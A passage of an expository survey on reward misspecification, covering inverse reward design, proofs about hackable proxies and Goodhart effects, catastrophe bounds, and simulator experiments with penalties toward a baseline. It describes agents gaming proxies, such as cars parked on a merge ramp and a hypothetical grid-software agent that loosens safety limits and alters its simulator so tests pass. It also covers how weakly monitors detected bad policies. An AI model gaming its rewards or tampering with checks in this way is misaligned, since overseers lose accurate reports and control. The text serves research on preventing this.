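The method starts with an assumption about designers, which is that they tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Suppose that a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w* be the true weights, which the robot doesn't know, and w̃ the weights that the designer wrote down. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. The assumption is then

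P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

The product w*·φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour, so designers are more likely to write rewards that produce behaviour they would value. The number β says how reliable they are, and at β = 0 they choose at random. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true weights:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is what the robot believed beforehand. Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward that the designer could have written.

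Suppose the designer can either penalise grass or ignore it. In training, the robot takes a detour if the reward penalises grass and crosses the grass if it doesn't. The robot starts with three equally likely hypotheses about what the designer wants, and β is 1.

| Possible true reward | True value of detour | True value of crossing grass | Chance that designer penalises grass | Robot's belief after seeing the penalty |
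|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass bad, lava harmless | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Grass bad, lava terrible | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Grass harmless, lava harmless | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The robot now gives a fairly high probability to grass being bad. It still gives the first two ideas equal probability, because they differ only over lava and there was no lava in training, so the absence of a lava penalty in the written reward is not evidence for either one.

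To act on this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot draw a sample of possible true rewards and choose the route whose worst-case score was highest. Usually at least one of the sampled rewards will penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes round. If it planned for the average instead, and treated lava as equally likely to be good or bad, it would value lava at zero and drive across.

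They tested this on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. Robots using the method avoided lava far better than robots that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors always agreed in training, but later one identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the cautious one headed for the square that both sensors identified as the target.

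In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square and had no feature that stood for lava. The method still helped, but it did worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, since it could only label lava as one of the three.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their method. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold, so they suggest having it ask the designer questions. The calculation requires solving a planning problem for many possible rewards, which is slow in anything larger than a small grid. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features that the robot can perceive.

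The assumption about designers may be the hardest to meet outside a simulation, where the researchers themselves acted as the designers. It allows for random errors, but the experts who judged one condition at a time all made the same error. Five of the 30 wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts. The method corrects for what a designer forgot to consider, but protects much less against a penalty that the designer considered and set too low. If a car crashed often in training under such a reward, the method would treat those crashes as evidence that the designer didn't much mind them.

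## What mathematics shows about optimising an imperfect proxy

Case reports and audits show that scores often differ from what designers want, but they don't show which differences matter. Several researchers have tried to work this out mathematically. They assume a true objective, a proxy and an optimiser, then prove what happens to the true objective as the proxy rises. The results range from a slower rise to a fall without limit, mostly because the assumptions differ.

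### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that are completely safe to optimise. They call a true reward and a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ is the expected return on the true reward and J₂ the expected return on the proxy. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. A tie in one ranking does not count as a disagreement.

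In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because raising the proxy score never lowers the true total, although the robot may neglect the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

Small changes in the true values can also make a proxy hackable. Suppose two rooms are worth 1 and 1.5, and the kitchen is worth 2. A proxy that counts all three equally is safe, but it becomes hackable if the kitchen's value rises to 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

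In these examples the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room on only some days, and the proxy is again the one that counts the attic and bedroom. Cleaning just the kitchen every day has a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 0. Cleaning just the attic every other day scores 0.5 on both. The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher, although neither reward function has changed.

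Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it is *equivalent* to the true reward, meaning it ranks all policies in the same order, or if one of the two rewards is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same score.

Suppose that two non-trivial rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. Some policy must then be best on both rewards, because otherwise the rewards would rank the best policy on one and the best policy on the other in opposite orders. For the same reason, some policy must be worst on both. We can therefore rescale each reward so that the shared worst policy scores 0 and the shared best policy scores 1.

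Now suppose that another policy scores 0.7 on the true reward and 0.4 on the proxy. We can build a mixed policy by tossing a weighted coin before each attempt, following the best policy with probability 0.55 and the worst one otherwise. This mixture scores 0.55 on both rewards, which is higher than the other policy's score on the proxy but lower than its score on the true reward. Such a reversal is impossible only if every policy has the same rescaled score on both rewards, which makes the rewards equivalent.

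The argument relies on a policy that remembers the coin toss for the whole attempt, but Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that respond only to the current situation. They describe each policy by its *visit counts*, which record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum of each reward multiplied by its count, so policies with equal returns lie on a flat surface. If two rewards are not equivalent, their surfaces cross, and an optimiser that can make small changes in every direction can raise one return while lowering the other.

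Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because this set still allows small policy changes in every direction. The remaining safe proxies rank policies exactly as the true reward does, such as the true reward doubled or with potential-based shaping added.

When the list of policies is finite, a proxy can be unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. Gradually changing the true reward until it reverses the order of two policies makes some pair tie before any pair has switched places, and the reward at that moment is such a proxy. Skalse and colleagues claimed that one exists for any finite list with at least two different sets of visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one straight line. With only two policies, for instance, any non-trivial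 proxy either ranks them as the true reward does, which makes it equivalent, or reverses them, which makes it hackable.

A firm that chooses among ten finished robots is therefore in a better position than one that trains a robot by adjusting its probabilities a little at a time. But the definition of hackability is very strict, because a single disagreement is enough, however small it is or unlikely the optimiser is to encounter it. The definition also counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value, which an optimiser has little reason to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

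Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and want a definition that separates reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the task. Skalse and colleagues themselves stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, so "hackable" is best read as "without a guarantee against hacking". They cite simulator experiments by Pan and others in which optimising a flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

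### Leaving out something that competes for resources

Suppose a robot has ten hours a week to divide between cleaning floors and cleaning windows. It spends x hours on floors and y on windows, so x + y = 10, and the owner's utility is √x + √y. Because of the square roots, each extra hour on a job adds less utility than the one before. The proxy is only x, the hours spent on floors.

| Hours on floors (proxy) | Hours on windows | Owner's utility |
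|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the robot starts with two hours on floors, optimising the proxy helps at first, because an extra hour does more good on floors than on windows. The gain peaks at five hours on floors and is gone by eight. Moving the last hour from windows to floors adds 0.16 for floors and takes away 1 for windows. The proxy rises throughout, so the owner cannot tell from it when the results start getting worse.

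In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the general case in which a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but the proxy includes only some of them. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources, and the robot keeps raising the proxy as far as it can. They show that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

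How much utility is lost depends on how bad the minimum is. In the example, hours can't go below zero, so utility never falls below 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that, under their conditions, optimising the proxy will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Savings are an attribute that can keep falling, because a person can go into debt. Suppose that x is spending, y is savings, and x + y is still 10. Let utility be −2^(−x) − 2^(−y). Utility is about −0.06 when both are 5, about −1 when savings are 0, and about −1,024 when savings are −10. Each further unit of debt roughly doubles the harm, while the extra spending brings almost no benefit. If the proxy counts only spending, the optimiser will borrow as much as the lender allows, so the lender's limit determines how low utility falls.

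The theorem also requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a *compact* set, which here means that the set doesn't extend to infinity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely describe this as a world where going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually ensure that this condition holds. Without them, an incomplete proxy may do no harm. If the owner's utility is 2x + y, an hour on floors is always worth twice an hour on windows, and counting only floors gives the best result.

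The condition is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that covers every incomplete proxy. The model assumes that attributes compete, but in practice some help each other. If clean windows let in the light that the robot's camera needs, the robot will wash them to help it clean the floors.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommendation system. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. If the proxy counts only revenue and quality, optimising it can first raise the total to 20, with all four at 5, but eventually lowers it to about 14, with revenue and quality at 7.07 each and the other two at zero. In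 their own simulation, every choice of two attributes for the proxy eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

One possible remedy is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute fixed. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but the robot would have to know what the designer left out. Another is to update the proxy as the world changes. In the floors example, the owner could count floors until they get five hours and then stop the robot.

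Updating the proxy works only if the robot doesn't waste resources. A robot that destroyed a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy could do damage before the first check, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. For a robot that wastes nothing, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility rises if the proxy always includes the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use and the robot moves slowly enough between updates. The person must therefore know what matters most at each stage, and the robot must not interfere with the updates.

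### When the score contains random error

A proxy can leave nothing out and still mislead, simply because it measures inaccurately. Suppose a developer generates many answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. Each answer's score S is its true value V plus an error N that has nothing to do with V:

S = V + N

Let V and N both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer with a high score is probably better than average, but it has probably also been lucky. Since V and N have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of the score:

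E[V | S = s] = s/2

Selecting from more answers then has the following average results:

| Answers generated | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with an error-free score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The developer gets half the quality that the score indicates, but generating more answers always helps. A noisier score lowers that fraction. If the error's standard deviation were 3, only a tenth of the winner's score would reflect real quality, though selecting by score would still do no harm.

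This reassuring result depends on the errors following a bell curve, whose tails are *light*, meaning that errors become rare extremely quickly as they get larger. When errors are *heavy-tailed*, one that is ten or a hundred times the usual size occasionally occurs. In Feldt's aircraft brake simulation, an arithmetic fault turned an enormous force into zero, an error far larger than the differences between sensible designs.

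For a simple comparison, suppose that half of all answers are good, with a value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0. The developer keeps every answer that scores above a cut-off c. A good answer passes if its error is above c − 1, and a bad one passes if its error is above c. The ratio of good to bad among those that pass is therefore

P(N > c − 1) / P(N > c)

The next table gives the share of good answers for three kinds of error. With exponential error, the chance that the error exceeds x is e^(−x). With power-law error, it is 1/x² for any x of at least 1.

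| Cut-off | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 61% |
| 11 | Almost 100% | 73% | 55% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 73% | 50% |

With power-law error, the lowest cut-off in the table works best, and five in eight answers pass it. Only about one in 10,000 passes the highest cut-off, and those answers are hardly better than ones picked at random. A good answer's one-point advantage matters when an error of 1 or 2 is enough to pass, but makes hardly any difference when passing requires an error of 100.

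The same thing happens if true values follow a bell curve instead of being either 0 or 1. As the cut-off rises, the average true value of the answers that pass falls back to the average for all answers. But if the true values have a heavier tail than the errors, an extreme score is good evidence of an exceptional answer. How the two tails compare therefore matters more than the size of a typical error.

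Developers often guard against over-optimisation by penalising a policy for departing from a trusted one. The penalty is usually based on *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This precaution can fail when the error has heavy tails. Suppose that a new policy gives an ordinary answer 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise gives one from the top hundred-millionth of all answers by score. With the power-law error above, those rare answers score about 20,000 on average, so the policy's mean score rises from 2.5 to over 22, while the share of good answers stays at about 50%. The KL divergence is at most 0.001 × ln(100,000,000), or only about 0.02.

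In all of these examples, selection at worst achieves nothing. But it does harm if large errors come with low value. Suppose every answer with an error above 10 is bad, because it consists of text that confuses the grader, as the Gaia2 agent's messages did. Then no good answer can score above 11, so any higher cut-off leaves only bad ones. Capping the score would rule out enormous errors, but a bad answer that earned the maximum would still tie with the best.

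### Why the true reward rises before it falls

In the floors example, true utility rises and then falls along a single line. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the same pattern for reinforcement learning in general, using the geometry of visit counts.

A walker wants to go north-east but has a compass that only shows north. Progress is the number of kilometres travelled east plus the number travelled north. The walker goes 2 km north, which is 2 km of progress, and reaches a long wall that runs 2 km west for every 1 km north. The only way to get further north is to follow the wall. At its far corner, the walker is 3 km north of the start but 2 km west of it, so following the compass, which helped in open country, has reduced progress from 2 km to 1 km along the wall.

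In reinforcement learning, the walker's position stands for a policy's visit counts. The walls are the limits on which visit counts are possible, since an agent that spends more time in one place must spend less in another. The true reward and the proxy are directions, and a policy's return under either one depends on how far the policy lies in that direction. Training usually starts from a fairly random policy, well away from the walls. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises the true return too. When the policy reaches a wall, it has to turn, and moving in the new direction may lower the true return.

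Each further wall forces another turn, and after each turn the proxy gains less over the same distance. Karwowski and colleagues prove this for *steepest ascent*, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and expect most training methods to behave similarly. The true reward therefore becomes more likely to fall as training goes on. A fall is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small.

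To see how often such falls happen, they generated many small worlds: open grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and worlds with random transitions. For each world, they drew two random reward functions, using one as the true reward and ten blends of the two as proxies. They then optimised each proxy at increasing strength, with weak optimisation leaving the policy close to random. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell.

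That figure includes every drop, even small ones, and depends on the worlds and rewards they chose to sample, so it doesn't estimate how often a proxy written by an engineer will fail. Still, the result shows that this pattern can appear even when nobody sets out to produce it. Karwowski and colleagues also point to a similar curve that other researchers found when training language models against a learned reward.

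They use the geometry to work out when to stop. Suppose a designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. With the proxy's direction scaled to length 1, training should stop as soon as

proxy gained / distance moved < sin θ

The walker gains 1 km north by following the wall for 2.24 km, a ratio of 0.45. North-east is 45 degrees from north, and the sine of that angle is 0.71, so under the rule the walker should stop at the wall. If the compass were wrong by at most 20 degrees, the sine would be 0.34 and the walker should carry on. Following the wall leads closer to the true destination, whichever side of north it lies on, as long as the error is below about 27 degrees.

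The rule stops before any true reward within the angle θ can fall, so it often stops too soon. If the walker had wanted to go north-west, which is also 45 degrees from north, progress would have risen from 2 to 5 along the wall, and stopping would have given up that gain. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of world. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

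Using the rule also requires a trustworthy bound on the angle. If the true reward lies further from the proxy than the designer believes, training may do as much damage as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the way the proxy was learned, or from expert judgements of the true reward. The rule also requires calculating visit counts, which is slow or imprecise in a large environment.

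### When a very capable agent causes a disaster

A fall from a peak may still leave people better off than they were at the start. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a flawed proxy would lead to something far worse than doing nothing useful. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not how an agent brings them about.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two reference points. The first is the best that a policy could do with no information about its environment or the designer's wishes. They compare this to a humanoid robot run by a random, untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but mostly harmless. The second is the result of a fully capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes. They take this to be much worse, because such an agent would rearrange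 the world for its own purpose and destroy most of what people value.

For example, they describe an agent that writes software for a power grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen when a safety device shuts something down, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a huge blackout rises.

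A designer can close any particular loophole of this kind once somebody has found it. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to close in advance, and they prove a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain:

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. The quantity D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If v is the safety threshold and u is a number slightly above the value that the agent with an unrelated goal achieves, then

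D = v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, so the designer can't give the agent a general rule, only something like a list of safe outcomes. Many of these outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the list needs about 1/p entries, and each entry takes some number of bits to identify.

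The bound may be modest or huge. With v = 0.5 and u = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, about the size of a long book. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. They define an outcome as a complete record of everything the coding agent will ever observe, which might take terabytes to specify, and the list might need millions or billions of entries.

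This argument depends heavily on the assumption that outcomes are unrelated. A person who says "keep the hospitals supplied with power" has ruled out a vast number of bad futures in one sentence. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a version in which outcomes are grouped by value. They argue that the number of bits could still be enormous, because whole groups may be as hard to attain as single outcomes. But even in this version, knowing the value of one group gives no information about the value of another. Whether a capable agent could learn human preferences from a practical amount of data depends largely on how much it can infer about some outcomes from others, and the theorem does not settle that question.

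They also show that a weaker agent can do well with a poor proxy. However few bits the designer supplies, some proxy within that limit lets the agent do better than an uninformed policy at some strength of optimisation. They call this *Goldilocks' Law*. The agent is given a KL penalty for moving away from harmless behaviour, and a large enough penalty keeps it from going too far. The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others, but it guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. The designer's own proxy may not be suitable, as the example with power-law errors shows, and the theorem gives no way to find the right strength of optimisation.

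In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the same three researchers reconsider how to measure a disaster. An early version of the other paper used an agent with an unrelated goal as a reference point. The researchers now criticise this approach because what such an agent would achieve depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious.

Their new scale runs between two other values. The *baseline value*, V∅, is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the value of a future that has no connection with what people want and is as simple as possible to describe. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

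V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with the game Minecraft, where a player spends a long time building a city out of blocks. A world in which every block is random takes only a few symbols of code to describe and almost certainly contains no city. Its value is close to the orthogonal value, so an agent that replaced the city with random blocks would undo all of the player's work. An enemy could do worse by building a city that the player hates. They leave this case out of the scale because they are concerned with misdirected rather than malicious agents.

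In a small grid world, Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0. An agent that achieved 9 would be an improvement even if 20 were possible. One that achieved 7 would have undone about a tenth of the benefit, like a robot that knocks over a vase, while one that achieved 1 would have undone nearly nine-tenths. Marklund and colleagues point out that hackability can't distinguish these cases, because it means only that two rewards rank some pair of policies differently. Their definition provides a scale but can't be used to predict where a particular agent will fall on it.

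### What makes a flawed proxy harmful

These results are compatible with each other. A proxy can be hackable and still work well, because the optimiser may never encounter the policies that it ranks wrongly. Whether it does harm depends on conditions such as these:

| Condition | Favours a harmless proxy | Favours a harmful proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of policies | A short list that the proxy ranks correctly | Any mixture or small adjustment |
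| Omitted attributes | They stay fixed, or help with what counts | They compete with what counts and can fall a long way |
| Errors in the score | Light-tailed and unrelated to value | Occasionally enormous, and largest for bad behaviour |
| Direction of the proxy | Close to the true reward | Far from it, with training pushed to the limit |
| Human preferences | A few lessons cover most outcomes | Each outcome needs its own judgement |

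The boat that circled the lagoon fits the second row, because every lap took time away from finishing the race. The aircraft brake fits the third row, because only a dangerously hard landing could produce the false zero.

Designers can't check most of these conditions by looking at the proxy alone. They also need at least some direct judgements of how well the highest-scoring behaviour meets the true objective, because a proxy can be accurate on ordinary behaviour and still fail on the behaviour it scores highest, as the Gaia2 verifier did.

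## Experiments in simulators and molecule design

Designers usually train a system on a proxy because the true objective is hard to measure. In a simulator, researchers can define one score as the true objective, train an agent on a different score as the proxy, and record both. If the true score falls while the proxy rises, they can repeat the run with another proxy, or with a stronger or weaker agent, to find out what made the difference. Case reports can't separate causes this way because they start from a failure that has already happened.

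*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic study of mis-specified rewards. It used four simulators: cars on a highway, a government's response to COVID-19, a device that gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane along a river.

### Three ways for a proxy to be wrong

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies and sorted them into three types:

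- *Wrong weights.* The proxy has the same ingredients as the true reward but in different proportions. For example, the true reward might penalise both long journeys and hard acceleration, while the proxy penalises acceleration too lightly.
- *Wrong concept.* The proxy captures the goal through a different quantity, such as average speed instead of journey time. Pan and colleagues call this an ontological error.
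- *Wrong scope.* The proxy covers only part of the area or period that matters. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

They then trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and checked whether the true reward fell.

| Simulator | Proxy | What is wrong | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
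| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of journey time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
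| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The third proxy shows how such a failure works. It is the average speed of all the cars in a simulation where cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway, while the true reward favours short journeys. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the agent controls the acceleration of a few. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and kept them there.

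To see why stopping raises the proxy, average speed, suppose there are always 20 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, everyone travels at 20 metres per second. If they stop, the highway cars can travel at 25, and the average over all 22 cars rises to 22.7. A highway car now covers a kilometre in 40 seconds instead of 50, but the ramp cars never arrive, so the average journey time grows for as long as the simulation runs.

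One flawed proxy, in the game Riverraid, did no harm. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, although the game gives points for destroying enemies. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, so the true score rose with the proxy. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game ran on, which let them survive without shooting.

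The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with the wrong concept, and the only one with the wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to rank the types. The five-in-nine rate is also not an estimate of how often proxies fail in practice, because the researchers wrote these proxies to study misspecification.

### Stronger agents and sudden shifts

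The experiments give better evidence about what happens as an agent gets stronger. Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. In the failing cases, larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

The researchers also varied the agent's strength in ways other than network size. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards both rose at first, and then the true reward fell. This proxy is listed as harmless in the table because larger networks did not lower the true reward, so the total of five depends partly on how the researchers measured strength. In the traffic simulator, they let the agent control its acceleration more finely, which left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true reward. In the COVID-19 simulator, more testing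 gave the agent better information about infections, and the true reward tended to fall slightly.

With four of the proxies, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular network size. Pan and colleagues call these drops *phase transitions*, and the stopped cars are one example. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally and could not have predicted from the trend that a larger network would block the ramp.

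Most of these failures occurred even though the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of an agent, once very early in training and again when its proxy reward was highest. The correlation was usually lower the second time but still clearly positive. It was negative only for the proxy that replaced journey time with average speed. Checking that the two rewards tend to rise together may therefore not reveal that a proxy will fail under optimisation.

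Because sudden shifts give little warning, the researchers also tested whether a monitor could identify a bad policy by comparing its actions with those of a trusted one, usually from a smaller network. They measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 89% on a traffic bottleneck task but only 45% on the COVID-19 proxy that ignored political cost, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

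Whether a result counts as a failure also depends on which score the researchers call the true one. In the COVID-19 simulator, the larger network imposed restrictions before hospitals were under much pressure, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Many people would call that good policy. It scores badly only because the true reward includes a political penalty for acting before the public can see a reason.

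For the insulin device, Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient who is short of money. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment, and the proxy was the risk to health. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Later researchers used the same simulator with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritised saving money on insulin. The two experiments show that an agent can sacrifice either goal for the other, but they don't show which goal a patient should prefer.

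### Keeping an agent close to a baseline

*Correlated Proxies*, a later paper by Laidlaw and colleagues, reused three of these simulators and again found large falls in true reward. In the traffic simulator, the agent also learned to block the ramp. This confirms that the earlier failures were not accidents of one set of training runs, but it doesn't test new settings. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to test a remedy for hacking, so they tuned the training to optimise the proxy fully and to make hacking occur without the remedy. Their results therefore can't show how often hacking occurs either.

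Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose proxies with ordinary behaviour in mind. Under normal driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. That link breaks when a car parks on the ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do. They therefore define reward hacking relative to a *baseline policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward in the situations and actions that the baseline produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the baseline. The definition excludes scores that were never related to the task, and policies that merely fall short of the ideal.

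Their remedy is to subtract a penalty when the agent's visit counts depart from the baseline's. The agent maximises

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the baseline. For each situation and action the new policy visits, χ² divides the new policy's frequency by the baseline's and subtracts 1, then averages the results over the new policy's visits. The more familiar KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If the agent does something 100 times as often as the baseline, each occurrence counts as 99 in the χ² average but only 4.6 in the KL average. The earlier policy that occasionally gives an answer with an enormous power-law error has a KL divergence of at most 0.02 but a χ² divergence of about 100.

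Applying the penalty to visits also matters. Developers of language models commonly penalise differences in *actions*, comparing what the two policies would do in the same situation. An insulin device that always gives slightly less than the baseline looks almost identical on that measure, but over time the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visits detects this drift. The earlier detectors also compared actions, which may explain some of their failures.

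Laidlaw and colleagues can't calculate the visit ratios directly in a large simulator, so they train a second network to distinguish the agent's situations and actions from the baseline's and use its output to estimate the ratios. They alternate between training this network and training the agent.

The next table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The tomato world is a small grid in which a robot should water plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. Both penalties in the table use χ².

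| Simulator | Baseline | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| COVID-19 | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.3 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −74,800 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomato world | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

The penalty on visits beat the baseline in all four environments. In traffic and insulin, it closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the baseline and an agent trained on the true reward, but in the COVID-19 simulator it closed only about a ninth. In the tomato world, it did better than the agent trained on the true reward, presumably because that agent's training did not find the best policy.

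These figures are for the best value of λ, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A designer who needs a proxy can't do that. In theory, λ should be proportional to √(1 − r²), but calculating r also requires the true reward, at least on a sample of the baseline's behaviour. A poor choice of λ can greatly reduce the true reward. In traffic, a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave a true reward of −54,350, almost as bad as no penalty. With insulin, a penalty five times as strong as the best one gave −113,300, which is worse than the baseline, although a strong penalty should in principle keep the agent close to it.

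The remedy also needs a decent baseline, because the theory behind it only limits how much worse than the baseline the agent can perform. If the baseline is dangerous, a slightly better policy may be too. The theory requires the agent to stay within what the baseline sometimes does, so its guarantee doesn't cover good strategies that the baseline never tries.

All the baselines in these experiments were competent. The traffic baseline imitated a model of human driving, and the insulin baseline imitated a controller that the simulator's original designers had tuned. The COVID-19 baseline drew partly on real government strategies. The tomato world baseline was a policy trained on the true reward, with 10% of its actions then made random. The researchers checked that the method still worked when they changed some technical settings, but did not try it with worse baselines.

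Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that this remedy gives only a weak guarantee in the worst case. They assume that the true reward could be any function with correlation r to the proxy under the baseline, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst such function. The resulting penalty is similar but has a different weight. With the proxy scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the original weight is √(1 − r²) and theirs is √(1 − r²)/r. At a correlation of 0.9, the weights are 0.44 and 0.48. At 0.2, they are 0.98 and 4.9, so the newer method applies a much larger penalty when the proxy correlates weakly with the true reward.

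Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results in five environments, as one would expect of a method trained for the worst case. They also find higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations, which is more useful to a designer. The method still depends on the baseline, because the worst possible reward has no lower limit in situations that the baseline never visits.

### Discounting rewards that look uncertain

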